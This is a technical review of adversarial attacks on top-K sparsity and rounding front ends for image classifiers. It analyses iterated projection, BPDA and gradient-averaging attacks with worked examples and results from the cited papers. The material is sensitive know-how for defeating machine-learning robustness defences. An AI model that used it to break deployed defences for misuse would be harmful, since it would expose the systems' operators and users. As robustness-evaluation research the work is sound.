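Including the extra coefficients made the attack stronger for T = 5, 10 and 15, but weaker for T = 1 and 20. Coefficients outside the support therefore matter to the attack. But it treats the extra coefficients as if the front end already kept them, which is a crude way to allow for swaps because most of them will stay outside the support.

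### The reversal on handwritten digits

Marzi and colleagues first reported the reversal for a top-K front end. They held the budget fixed and retrained their 3-versus-7 SVM for each value of K/N. They attributed the white-box attack's weakness at larger K/N to the high-SNR condition no longer holding, so that it was "attacking the 'wrong subspace'".

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found the same pattern with a different wavelet, and again when they held K/N at 2% and raised the budget. Both papers plot the reversal but don't give a number for where the curves cross.

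Retraining cannot explain the reversal, because both attacks are run against the same classifier at each value of K/N. A general weakening of the attacks cannot explain it either, because the semi-white-box attack must also pass through the front end. The subspace explanation fits, but the papers' argument for it is a little loose. Proposition 1 gives a sufficient condition for the support to stay the same, so when that condition fails, we know only that the support might change. Better evidence comes from the iterated projection attack, which recomputes the support from the altered picture and did better than the one-shot attack in the region where the order had reversed.

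Both papers treat the reversal as having little practical interest, because a front end that keeps many coefficients removes too little of the attack to be worth using, and a large-budget perturbation is plainly visible. That is reasonable when choosing K, but the reversal still matters when measuring robustness. A graph drawn with the one-shot attack alone would make the front end look better than it is at the settings where it is weakest.

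The dismissal also fits the deep network less well. The one-step attack on that network did less damage when its gradient included the projection. The front end it targeted kept 3.5% of coefficients, which is within the recommended range, and the attack's budget was the one Gopalakrishnan and colleagues used for their main results on that network. Flipping switches may also have contributed, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the support.

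### Why keeping more coefficients makes the support less stable

In the three-pixel picture with K = 1, the front end keeps only the first pixel. The support gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a budget of 0.1 cannot change the support. With K = 2 the gap is only 0.05, so the same budget can change the support.

In a larger image, the coefficients sorted by size usually fall steeply at first and then level off. A small K puts the cut-off on the steep part, where neighbouring coefficients differ a lot, whereas a large K puts it on the flat part, where many coefficients are almost equal and a small perturbation reorders them.

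Suppose that a 784-pixel picture has coefficients of 8, 8/2, 8/3 and so on, from largest to smallest. Its energy is about 105, close to that of the digit with 100 white pixels. A sign attack with budget ε whose signs follow no particular pattern changes each coefficient by about ε, so a typical change is 0.1 when the budget is 0.1.

| | K = 16 (2% of N) | K = 80 (10% of N) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest kept coefficient | 0.5 | 0.1 |
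| Support gap | 0.029 | 0.0012 |
| Kept coefficients less than 0.1 above the smallest kept one | 3 of 16 | 40 of 80 |

At K = 16, only the last few places in the support could easily change. At K = 80, half of the kept coefficients are close to the cut-off, and all 704 dropped ones are less than 0.1 below it. Raising the budget also puts more coefficients at risk. At K = 16, a typical change of 0.3 puts six of the 16 kept coefficients at risk instead of three.

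Neither setting meets the condition that guarantees an unchanged support at ε = 0.1. Even the most localised basis has M = 1, which requires a gap of more than 0.2. So for pictures like this one, the practical question is how much of the support changes and whether the new coefficients affect the score.

The one-shot attack can also change the support more than this calculation suggests. It concentrates its effect on the kept coefficients, so they move further than they would under a random perturbation. Coefficients that raise the score tend to shrink, which brings them closer to the cut-off.

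Knowing the support also becomes less useful as K grows. For normally distributed weights and a fixed support, the one-shot projected attack is on average at most √(N/K) times as strong as the semi-white-box attack. This upper bound is about seven when the front end keeps 2% of coefficients and 1.4 when it keeps half. At large K, the attacker therefore has a worse estimate of the support and gains less from it, so it takes fewer mistakes before the semi-white-box attack is stronger.

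### How much did the support change in practice?

In an appendix, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues plotted histograms of how many coefficients the supports of the clean and altered pictures shared, for attacks on both the linear SVM and the four-layer network. They conclude that the high-SNR condition is "approximately satisfied" for most pictures. The histograms measure the overlap only after particular attacks, so they do not show that most pictures pass the test in Proposition 1, or that no other perturbation could change their supports more.

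Some pictures had low overlap. On these, the attack could distort the front end's output considerably by moving the support, but this did not necessarily lead to a wrong answer. For both low and high overlap, the paper shows one picture on which the defence succeeded and one on which it failed. Gopalakrishnan's dissertation identifies the attacks in these examples as one-shot projected attacks on the SVM, with a budget of 0.1 and 2% of coefficients kept.

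The distribution of overlap was almost identical for pictures on which the defence failed and those on which it succeeded. Overlap would have been lower for the failures if changes of support were the main way to beat the defence, and lower for the successes if such changes mostly protected the classifier by disrupting the attack.

One reason is that an attack can succeed with complete overlap, without changing the support, if the projected perturbation is large enough to move the score past zero, as the theory for a fixed support allows. Another is that overlap counts coefficients without regard to their weights. In the three-pixel example, the one-shot attack leaves one of the two kept pixels in place whether the third weight is 3 or −3, but the score ends at 2.25 in one case and −0.45 in the other. If swaps help the attacker on some pictures and hurt on others, the histograms for failures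 and successes can look alike even though individual swaps decide the outcome.

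## How does re-estimating the subspace at each step repair the attack?

The one-shot attacker finds the support of the clean picture and never checks it again. To repair the attack, the attacker can run the front end on the altered picture, see which coefficients it keeps now, and aim at those instead. The new perturbation may move the support again, so the attacker has to repeat the check. Marzi and colleagues remarked that attacks of this kind are easy to devise, but left them out of their paper. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues described one and tested it.

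### The iterated projection attack

To lower the score of a linear classifier, the attacker takes these steps:

1. Start with the semi-white-box perturbation, e = −ε sign(w).
2. Find the K largest coefficients of the altered picture, x + e.
3. Project w onto the subspace that their basis vectors span, which gives P′w.
4. Replace e with −ε sign(P′w). The sign of zero is zero, so a pixel with no weight in P′w goes back to its original value.
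5. Return to step 2.

To raise the score, the attacker drops the minus signs. Each round needs only a wavelet transform, a sort and an inverse transform.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest the semi-white-box start as one possibility. The algorithm can also start from the clean picture, and its first round then produces the one-shot projected attack. An attacker who runs the algorithm from both starts and keeps the best result therefore does at least as well on every picture as with either of the simpler attacks. If the white-box attack worked this way, the reversal on handwritten digits could not occur.

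Re-estimating the subspace repairs the attack on the three-pixel picture (1, 0.5, 0.45). With weights (1, 1, −3) and a budget of 0.1, the one-shot attack led the front end to keep pixels 1 and 3 and lowered the score to −0.45. In the next round the attacker projects w onto those two pixels, which gives (1, 0, −3), so the attacker darkens pixel 1 and brightens pixel 3. The altered picture is (0.9, 0.5, 0.55) and its score is −0.75, the lowest that any perturbation within the budget can reach. Further rounds change nothing.

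Gopalakrishnan and colleagues plotted the attack's results for the 3-versus-7 SVM in two graphs. One fixes the budget at 0.1 and varies the share of coefficients kept from 1% to 20%, and the other fixes the share at 2% and varies the budget from 0 to 1. In both graphs, the iterated attack has an advantage in the low-SNR region, where the support is unstable, but the paper doesn't give the SVM's accuracies under this attack or the number of rounds. It is also unclear which algorithm produced the curves, because Gopalakrishnan's dissertation describes the same experiment with a different formula, which takes smaller steps.

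### The attack can go round in circles

If the third weight is 3 instead of −3, the algorithm never settles.

| Round | Support used | Altered picture | Pixels kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | (0.9, 0.4, 0.35) | 1 and 2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | (0.9, 0.4, 0.45) | 1 and 3 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | (0.9, 0.5, 0.35) | 1 and 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | (0.9, 0.4, 0.45) | 1 and 3 | 2.25 |
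| 4 | 1 and 3 | (0.9, 0.5, 0.35) | 1 and 2 | 1.4 |

The attacker darkens whichever of pixels 2 and 3 the front end currently keeps and restores the other to its original brightness. The restored pixel then becomes the brighter of the two. The best perturbation darkens both, but the formula never produces it because one of the two pixels always has zero weight in P′w.

The starting perturbation was the best of the whole run. Suppose the classifier changes its answer when the score falls below 1.35. The starting perturbation then succeeds and every later one fails, so a program that returns the final perturbation will report that the picture is robust, however long it runs. The attacker has to keep the best perturbation found so far.

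Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD implementations in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last point even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier. They call this a silent success and suggest wrapping the attack in a function that records the best point along the way.

Ordinary PGD can cycle too. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) observed in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that PGD with a fixed step size often ends up alternating between two points on the edge of the budget. Each step uses only the gradient at the current point, so PGD repeats the same path once it returns to an earlier point. Doldo and colleagues stopped the attack when that happened, which cut computation by up to 96% without changing the measured robustness.

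The same method works for the iterated projection attack. Each new perturbation depends only on the support of the last altered picture, and there are finitely many supports, so the algorithm must eventually settle or cycle. The attacker can stop as soon as a support repeats.

The algorithm can, however, converge to a much worse answer than the one it started with. Suppose the weights are again (1, 1, −3), but the third pixel starts at 0.35. The semi-white-box perturbation gives (0.9, 0.4, 0.45), the front end keeps pixels 1 and 3, and the score is −0.45. In round 1 the attacker restores pixel 2 to 0.5, so the front end keeps it instead of pixel 3, and the score rises to 1.4. In round 2 the attacker darkens pixel 2 again but restores pixel 3 to 0.35. The score is now 1.3 and stays there.

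### Smaller steps

In the dissertation's version, the attacker adds a small step to the existing perturbation instead of replacing it:

e ← e − δ sign(P′w), with δ smaller than ε.

The reason Gopalakrishnan gives is to stop the support from varying too much between iterations. The attacker must also clip e to the budget after each step, as in PGD. The dissertation's formula for the SVM omits this clipping, but its iterative attack on neural networks includes it.

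The earlier condition for two coefficients to keep their order also applies to a single step, with δ in place of ε. A kept coefficient i and a dropped coefficient j can change places in one step only if their current sizes differ by at most δ(‖ψ_i‖₁ + ‖ψ_j‖₁). If each step uses a tenth of the total budget, this limit is a tenth of the limit for the full budget.

In the example that cycled, with weights (1, 1, 3) and the third pixel at 0.45, an attack with δ = 0.02 starting from the clean picture darkens the first two pixels and lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.46 and then 1.42. At the third step pixel 2 drops to 0.44, pixel 3 replaces it, and the score rises to 2.29. The attacker now darkens pixel 3 without restoring pixel 2, so pixel 2 soon returns. The two pixels keep replacing each other until the picture reaches (0.9, 0.4, 0.39) after eight steps. The score is then 1.3, the lowest possible,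 and the attack stays there.

The attack still does not improve at every step. After seven steps the score was 2.13, so an attacker who stopped there and returned the last point would have done worse than leaving the picture unchanged. Small steps do not rule out cycles in general, since the PGD runs that Doldo and colleagues studied cycled even though their steps were also smaller than the budget.

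Small steps can also settle on a bad answer, as in the earlier example with weights (1, 1, −3) and the third pixel at 0.35. An attacker who starts from the clean picture darkens pixels 1 and 2 until they reach the limit. Pixel 2 stops at 0.4, still above pixel 3, and the score stops at 1.3. The attacker never brightens pixel 3, because the front end drops it at every step and P′w therefore has no component along it. Starting from the semi-white-box perturbation solves this, because pixel 3 is then already in the support. Small steps from there leave the score at −0.45, which is the best the attacker can achieve. The starting point can therefore matter more than the number of steps, and random starts are useful for the same reason.

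### What an exact attack would need

The 2018 papers do not derive an exact attack on a linear classifier behind a top-K front end. The derivation below uses only their definition of the front end.

The difficulty is that the support depends on e. Suppose the attacker decides in advance which support S the altered picture should have, and whether each kept coefficient should be positive or negative. Write s_k = +1 or −1 for that choice. The score is then

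Σ (ψ_k·w)(ψ_k·(x + e)), summed over the coefficients in S,

which is linear in e. The altered picture has the chosen support and signs if there is a threshold t ≥ 0 such that

- s_k ψ_k·(x + e) ≥ t for every coefficient in S,
- −t ≤ ψ_j·(x + e) ≤ t for every coefficient outside S, and
- −ε ≤ e_i ≤ ε for every pixel.

These conditions are linear in e and t, so minimising a linear function under them is a linear programme, which computers solve exactly and quickly even with thousands of variables. The conditions allow ties at the threshold, so the optimum may lie at the edge of a swap. The signs are needed because "at least t in size" allows two separate ranges, one positive and one negative, and a linear programme cannot handle both at once. Limits that keep every pixel between black and white would add more linear constraints.

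The exact attack solves one linear programme for each combination of support and signs, discards the combinations that no perturbation can satisfy, and uses the best remaining solution.

For the original three-pixel picture with weights (1, 1, 3), the budget is too small to change any pixel's sign or push pixel 1 out of the support, so only two programmes remain. If the front end keeps pixels 1 and 2, the lowest score is 1.3. If it keeps pixels 1 and 3, pixel 3 must be at least as bright as pixel 2, which cannot go below 0.4, so the lowest score is 0.9 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.1. The exact answer is the smaller of the two scores, 1.3.

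The solution also shows why the iteration cycles. To darken pixels 1 and 2 fully and still have the front end keep them, the attacker must also darken pixel 3 by at least 0.05, solely to stop the front end from keeping it. The iterated projection formula omits this ranking constraint, which the linear programme includes.

When the iterated attack settles, its final perturbation is the best one for a fixed support, and the altered picture has that support, so the attack has solved one of the linear programmes exactly. In the example that settled at 1.3, the attack found the optimum for pixels 1 and 2, but the overall optimum, −0.45, required pixels 1 and 3.

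A 784-pixel picture with K = 16 has about 8 × 10³² possible supports, and counting the sign patterns for each gives about 5 × 10³⁷ linear programmes. Most are impossible within the budget, and the attacker can rule many out in advance because the size of coefficient k can change by at most ε‖ψ_k‖₁. Some coefficients are therefore certain to stay in the support, and others may be certain to stay out.

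How much this helps depends on the basis. In the earlier model picture, the coefficients are 8, 8/2, 8/3 and so on, and the budget is 0.1. If each basis vector is a single pixel, the 11 largest coefficients always stay, and everything from the 27th onwards always stays out. That leaves 15 candidates for 5 places, or 3,003 possible supports. None of the candidates can change sign, so each support needs only one linear programme, and a computer could solve all of them. But if each basis vector spreads evenly over 16 pixels, only the six largest coefficients are certain to stay, and the test excludes none of the others, which leaves about 2 × 10²² possible supports.

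A more efficient search could discard many supports at once. Mixed-integer programming does this by combining linear constraints with yes-or-no choices, here whether to keep each coefficient. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues mention such solvers as a way to verify neural networks, but note that their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A linear classifier is much simpler than a neural network, but the solver would still have to choose the support.

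An iterated attack that runs for 20 rounds tries at most 20 supports, so if it fails on a picture, it may have tried the wrong ones. The 2018 curves can therefore show that the iterated attack is stronger than the one-shot attack in the unstable region, but not that it is close to the strongest attack. Comparing it with the exact solution on pictures that have only a few thousand possible supports would give some idea of how much it misses.

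### Is the unstable region of practical interest?

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues called the unstable region "not of practical interest" because a large K gives too little protection and a large ε is visible.

Gopalakrishnan's later results suggest that the argument about K carries over poorly from handwritten digits to photographs. The dissertation tests a front end on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with an attack budget of 2/255. Keeping 3.5% of the brightness coefficients and 1% of those in each of two colour channels cut accuracy on unattacked pictures from 91.11% to 62.30%. The most successful version kept 50% and 25%, and combined the front end with adversarial training (training the network on attacked pictures). Its accuracy under attack was 67.21%, compared with 66.82% for adversarial training alone.

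The best front end on photographs had a large K. The budget was also much smaller than for the digits, about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes swaps less likely. But the gain was only 0.39 percentage points. If the attack failed to find an adversarial example for just one picture in 250 because it used the wrong subspace, that would account for the whole improvement.

The argument about visibility is even weaker. A visible perturbation can leave a digit legible, and an attacker does not always need to go unnoticed. The dissertation itself compares defences on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where accuracy under attack was 13.15% for a network with the front end and 90.57% for one with adversarial training. Gopalakrishnan finds the low figure unsurprising because the theory covers only the high-SNR regime, but a user choosing between these defences would want to know about it.

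Even at the recommended settings, some pictures can be unstable, because stability depends on the individual picture as well as on K and ε. The front end keeps the same number of coefficients for every digit, however simple or complicated the digit is. With K = 16, a picture with exactly 16 nonzero coefficients, the smallest of them 0.5, has a support gap of 0.5. The model picture above also has a smallest kept coefficient of 0.5, but its gap is only 0.029. The low-overlap digits in Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' appendix, some of them at K/N = 2% and ε = 0.1, confirm that real pictures differ in this way.

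Even a few such pictures can matter, because robust accuracy is a count of pictures. At these settings, the defended SVM had an error rate of 4.63% under the one-shot attack. If the attack failed on another 2% of pictures only because the support moved, and a better perturbation existed for them, the true error rate would be at least 6.63%, over 40% higher than measured. Nobody has published the actual share of such pictures. The averages suggest that it is small for this SVM, since the iterated attack's reported advantage was in the low-SNR region, but averages can hide a few pictures on which only the iterated attack succeeds.

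An evaluation at the recommended settings should therefore still run the iterated attack on every picture. For a linear classifier, this takes very little computation. The attacker can start from the clean picture, the semi-white-box perturbation and a few random points, try both full and small steps from each, and count the picture as broken if any perturbation reached during these runs changes the classifier's answer.

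## What gradient should an attack on a deep network send through the selection step?

The iterated projection attack projects the classifier's weights onto the current subspace. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so the attacker follows gradients instead. This requires differentiating through every step between the picture and the loss, including the step where the front end selects its K coefficients. Attackers can handle that step in several ways, and the choice has changed measured accuracy by between a fraction of a percentage point and more than 20 percentage points.

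### A network with two kinds of switch

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a linear function of its inputs (a weighted sum minus a constant) and outputs the result if it is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero.

Suppose a network has one layer of such units. Unit i computes w_i·x − b_i, and the output multiplies the result by a weight v_i. If s_i(x) is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the score is

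y(x) = Σ s_i(x) v_i (w_i·x − b_i) = w_eq(x)·x − b_eq(x), where w_eq(x) = Σ s_i(x) v_i w_i.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call this the locally linear model. Until a switch flips, the network is a linear classifier whose weights, w_eq, are the gradient of its score.

For example, take a picture with two pixels and a network that adds the outputs of two ReLU units, whose inputs are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − 0.2. At (0.5, 0.4) both units are on, so the score is x₁ − 0.2 and the weights on the pixels are (1, 0). At (0.4, 0.5) the first unit is off, so the score is x₂ − 0.2 and the weights are (0, 1). Halfway between, at (0.45, 0.45), both formulas give 0.25. A ReLU switches on or off where its input is zero, so the slope of the score changes there but the score does not jump.

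When a ReLU switches on or off, the gradient of the score changes but the score itself does not jump. A top-K front end adds switches that can make the score jump, because one coefficient can replace another in the top K. A jump like this may erase everything a gradient attack has gained.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried to show that ReLU flips are rare when the attacker takes small steps. According to their Theorem 3, the share of units that keep their state approaches 1 as the number of pixels N grows. But the proof assumes that each constant b_i is at least a fixed multiple of ‖w_i‖₁, which grows in proportion to N, while w_i·x stays about the same size. Under that assumption, nearly every unit is either on for all pictures or off for all pictures, so the network is close to linear from the start. Their measurements are better evidence. In a 1,000-step attack on their four-layer network,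 each step flipped a relatively small share of units on average.

### The derivative of top-K selection

The front end turns x into Px, where P is the projection onto the support's subspace. Because P depends on x, the derivative of Px is P plus a term for the change in P. That term is zero between swaps, where P is constant, but at a swap P jumps and the derivative does not exist.

The exact derivative of the front end is the projection P, so the exact gradient for the whole system is Pw_eq, with w_eq evaluated at the picture the front end outputs. This holds only until the next flip or swap. The gradient also has no component along any dropped coefficient, however close that coefficient is to the cut-off.

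Top-k layers inside neural networks cause the same problem. *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* (Vivier-Ardisson, Parmentier and colleagues, 2026) describes the derivative of the top-k mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks the selected items, as "either zero or undefined". A front end that multiplies the coefficients by this mask still has a useful derivative for the kept coefficients, but not for the choice of which to keep.

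### Running the defence forwards and a substitute backwards

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for defences whose derivative is missing or misleading. The attacker runs the real defence on the picture, so the loss is correct. The attacker then backpropagates from the loss, but replaces the derivative of the problematic step with that of a smooth function that behaves similarly.

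If a front end g roughly reproduces its input, the simplest substitute is the identity, which has derivative 1. The attacker takes the network's gradient at g(x) and applies it directly to x. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack because each step is slightly wrong. They also tried using the substitute on both the forward and backward passes, which was either completely ineffective or many times less effective.

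For a linear classifier, BPDA with the identity is the same as the semi-white-box attack, because the gradient is w everywhere. In a deep network the two differ, because the BPDA attacker evaluates the gradient at the front end's output and so knows which ReLUs are on.

An attacker facing a top-K front end does not strictly need BPDA, because the exact derivative exists almost everywhere. But Athalye and colleagues point out that BPDA can give a more useful gradient even for a network that is already differentiable, and the 2018 experiments on handwritten digits support this.

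### Three backward passes on handwritten digits

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attacked their four-layer MNIST network with three different backward passes through the front end. The attack budget was 0.2, and the front end kept 3.5% of coefficients. The first backward pass used the identity, the second used the exact projection, and the third used the iterated projection, re-estimating the support 20 times within each attack step.

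They combined these with several attacks, including one of their own. FGSM follows the gradient of the loss, which mixes the scores of all ten categories. Their locally linear attack instead tries each wrong category and chooses the one whose score it can raise most relative to the correct one. Without a front end, this one-step attack cut accuracy to 28.43%, compared with 42.01% for FGSM.

With the front end, the accuracies under attack were:

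| Attack | Identity | Projection | Iterated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally linear, one step | 82.02% | 86.08% | 78.27% |
| FGSM, one step | 85.35% | 88.18% | 85.84% |
| Iterative locally linear | 76.00% | 77.27% | 74.38% |
| Iterative FGSM | 74.97% | 79.88% | 75.33% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 74.79% | 73.55% | Not reported |
| PGD, 100 random restarts | 64.62% | 65.48% | 61.04% |

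The exact projection gave the weakest attack in every row except the one with momentum. Large steps partly explain this for the one-step attacks, which use the whole perturbation budget on a gradient that may stop being correct almost immediately. But iterative FGSM takes steps of only 0.01, and the exact projection still left accuracy nearly five percentage points higher than the identity did. A likely reason is that the identity, like the semi-white-box attack, also perturbs the dropped coefficients.

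Momentum may have helped the projection because it adds earlier gradients to the current one. If the support has changed since those earlier steps, the accumulated direction includes coefficients that the front end now drops. The experiment does not test this explanation.

Iterating the projection made the attack stronger in all five rows where the paper reports results with and without iteration. Compared with the identity, the iterated projection was clearly better for both locally linear attacks and for PGD, and slightly worse for both versions of FGSM. The PGD runs and the iterative locally linear attack with the iterated projection took 100 steps of 0.05, while the other iterative attacks took 1,000 steps of 0.01. This difference probably matters little. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues varied the steps for iterative FGSM with the identity, accuracy stayed between 74.97% and 75.52%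 in all but one setting. The exception was 20 steps of 0.01, which left accuracy at 80.84% and can reach the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction.

Random restarts made a bigger difference than the backward pass did. With the front end in place, PGD with 100 restarts left accuracy 10 to 14 points lower than iterative FGSM with the same backward pass. Restarts lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on the undefended network, but iterative FGSM had already reduced it to 6.34%. As a share of the accuracy left after iterative FGSM, the drop was 19% without the front end and 14% to 19% with it, so the larger drop in points doesn't show that the front end breaks up the loss landscape.

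In the paper's table, the iterated projection beat BPDA with the identity by 3.6 points when both had 100 restarts. This weakens the paper's claim that the defence is robust to the techniques of Athalye and colleagues. The table also gives the accuracy under each backward pass separately. An attacker can run all three on each picture and needs only one to work, so the accuracy under the combined attack would be 61.04% or lower.

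The identity gradient carries information about this network. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues used it in an attack that limits the overall (ℓ2) size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, accuracy fell to 0.92%. But about 94% of those perturbations exceeded the 0.2 budget, so this result does not show that the defence fails at that budget.

### Rounding the kept coefficients

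The same research group used rounding to remove the part of a perturbation that remains in the kept coefficients. In *Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs*, Bakiskan, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2020) trained filters so that their outputs on clean pictures form separate clusters, then rounded each output to the level of its cluster.

If the clusters are far enough apart, rounding removes the perturbation completely. A perturbation within the budget can change the output of a filter with weights w by at most ε‖w‖₁, so no output can cross a threshold if neighbouring clusters are more than 2ε‖w‖₁ apart and the rounding threshold lies midway between them. The argument is the same as for the support gap, except that each output must stay on the same side of a fixed threshold rather than keep its rank among the other outputs.

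Real pictures do not separate so neatly, and the attack gets through where outputs lie near a threshold. The table gives accuracies for the polarizing front end and for adversarial training, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion MNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures. The single run took 20 steps, and PGD took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

| | No attack | Single run | PGD |
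|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, polarizing front end | 99.1% | 86.5% | 70.8% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 97.5% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Fashion MNIST, polarizing front end | 87.3% | 54.9% | 44.5% |
| Fashion MNIST, adversarial training | 83.8% | 75.6% | 74.1% |

The longer attack reduced accuracy by at most 3.3 points for the adversarially trained networks and by more than 10 points for the polarizing front end. This suggests that single runs often got stuck on the front end and that more restarts might have lowered its accuracy further.

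Rounding also blocks the attacker's gradient, because a rounded output is constant between thresholds and its exact derivative there is zero. Bakiskan, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues therefore used BPDA, and found that the identity was the most effective substitute for the rounding in the backward pass.

In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues combined rounding with top-K selection on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Like the group's sparse coding front end, the defence describes patches with a dictionary of 500 patterns, but it keeps the 50 largest coefficients. It then drops each of these with 95% probability, sets any below a threshold to zero, and replaces each of the rest with its sign multiplied by a fixed factor for its pattern. A small decoder network turns the result back into an array of the original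 size for the classifier.

The threshold is three times the largest change the attacker can make to a coefficient. The attacker therefore cannot turn a positive value into a negative one, and can only delete coefficients or insert new ones. The outcome depends almost entirely on the support, which is the set of coefficients that the selection step keeps.

They ran two main attacks at a budget of 8/255. The white-box attack sent gradients only through the coefficients that survived selection, using a smooth substitute for the thresholding and rounding. The transfer attack built its perturbations on a related network with the same dictionary and a decoder trained to reproduce the picture, then applied them to the defence. They also removed parts of the front end one at a time and retrained the rest.

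| Front end | No attack | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without thresholding and rounding | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| Without top-K selection | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

Thresholding and rounding raised accuracy under the white-box attack by almost 23 points, but under the transfer attack by only 1.6. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from making the gradient less useful to the attacker. The difference between the attacks was even more extreme without random dropping. The white-box attack caused almost no misclassifications, while perturbations made for a different network caused the classifier to misclassify more than half of the photographs it had got right.

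The transfer attack worked because the identity gradient suited the sibling, whose decoder reproduced the picture. When the attackers treated the real defence's entire front end, including the decoder, as the identity, its accuracy stayed at 79.48%, almost the same as with no attack. The same method cut the sibling's accuracy to 30.01%. The real decoder had learned only to help the classifier, so its output did not need to resemble the photograph, and the identity was a poor approximation of it. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues reported the transfer result as their worst case, which put the defence slightly below adversarial training.

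### Gradients through coefficients just outside the support

The sparse coding front end that Bakiskan and colleagues published in 2021 leaves out the random dropping but still selects and rounds. The 2T gradient described earlier is a compromise between the exact projection and the identity, because it covers the coefficients most likely to enter the support but not the hundreds that probably never will. Bakiskan and colleagues also tried 5T and 10T, and 2T generally worked best.

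They tested the wider gradient with more restarts as well. All runs in the table took 40 steps unless it gives another number.

| Attack | T = 15 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through T, one run of 1,000 steps | 57.13% | 51.39% |
| Gradient through T, 10 restarts | 46.89% | 40.96% |
| Gradient through 2T, 10 restarts | 44.55% | 45.27% |
| Gradient through T, 100 restarts | 38.43% | 32.63% |
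| Gradient through 2T, 100 restarts | 37.33% | 37.25% |

For T = 15, the two changes together lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, and restarts alone accounted for 8.5 of those. For T = 20, the wider gradient still weakened the attack by more than four points with 100 restarts. The theory of the front end does not predict this reversal, so an evaluator could not have known in advance which gradient to use. One long run was far weaker than several short ones, and the gain from 10 to 100 restarts is no evidence that accuracy had stopped falling.

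This also affects comparisons between settings. Bakiskan and colleagues chose T = 15 for their main results because it balanced accuracy with and without an attack well. But if the attack falls short of the strongest possible attack by different amounts at different settings, choosing a setting by its measured robustness favours those where the attack is weaker.

The front end was 37.33% accurate under attack, compared with 43.27% for an adversarially trained network. It was more accurate than that network on unattacked photographs and under attacks limited by two other norms. No one appears to have published an independent attack on the front end since.

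### Top-K selection inside the network

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposes a defence designed to cause the attacker this difficulty. It replaces the ReLUs throughout a network with k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero. In its most robust version, k was 10% of each layer's outputs. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs an early layer keeps, which changes the values the next layer selects from, and so on through the network.

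They proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even a small change in the direction of the input almost certainly changes the set of winners. The score is then made up of small linear pieces with jumps between them, and a gradient describes only one piece. They argued that training still works because it changes the weights instead of the picture, and the score jumps much less often when the weights change.

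Xiao and colleagues expected BPDA to fail as well, because they knew of no smooth substitute for k-winners-take-all and argued that any substitute's errors would build up from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, their network's worst-case accuracy after ordinary training was 13.1%, compared with 0% for the same network with ReLUs. With adversarial training, the figures were 50.7% and 43.6%.

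Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) soon broke the defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss close to a clean image. It stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level and stayed roughly constant again, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. PGD was following the slope of each plateau, which gave no information about the jumps at its edges.

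Their final attack averaged over 20,000 normally distributed random perturbations at each step, with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the whole budget. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, for which they quote an original figure of 50.0%.

The defence had therefore made adversarial training much worse. The attack used in training could not reliably find adversarial examples, so the network learned to resist an attack that was already failing.

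Xiao and colleagues checked whether black-box attacks beat white-box ones, which is one common sign of a misleading gradient, and found that they did not. But their black-box attacks transferred perturbations from other networks, and Tramèr and colleagues note that such attacks are often weak. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) adds that the original tests left out a black-box attacker who both has the training data and can query the network.

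### Why averaging finds a direction that lasts

The previous section's example, where small steps got stuck, shows how averaging helps. The picture's pixels are (1, 0.5, 0.35), the weights are (1, 1, −3), the front end keeps two pixels and the budget is 0.1. The exact gradient there is (1, 1, 0), so a step along it does not change pixel 3.

Suppose the attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel, computes the exact gradient, and repeats this many times. In about 86% of the noisy pictures, the front end keeps pixels 1 and 2, and the gradient is (1, 1, 0). In the other 14%, it keeps pixel 3 instead of pixel 2, and the gradient is (1, 0, −3). The average gradient is about (1, 0.86, −0.43). An attacker who steps against its signs darkens pixels 1 and 2 and brightens pixel 3, which gives the lowest possible score, −0.45.

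In a deep network, nearly every random point may have its own set of switches. The gradient at each point combines a direction shared by most of the region with a part that depends on the local switches. These local parts point in different directions, so they mostly cancel when averaged. If they are independent, averaging 20,000 gradients reduces the noise in a single gradient by a factor of about 141, which makes the shared direction visible. The random noise used to sample the points must not be much narrower than the attack budget, or the average will describe only a small part of the region the attacker can reach.

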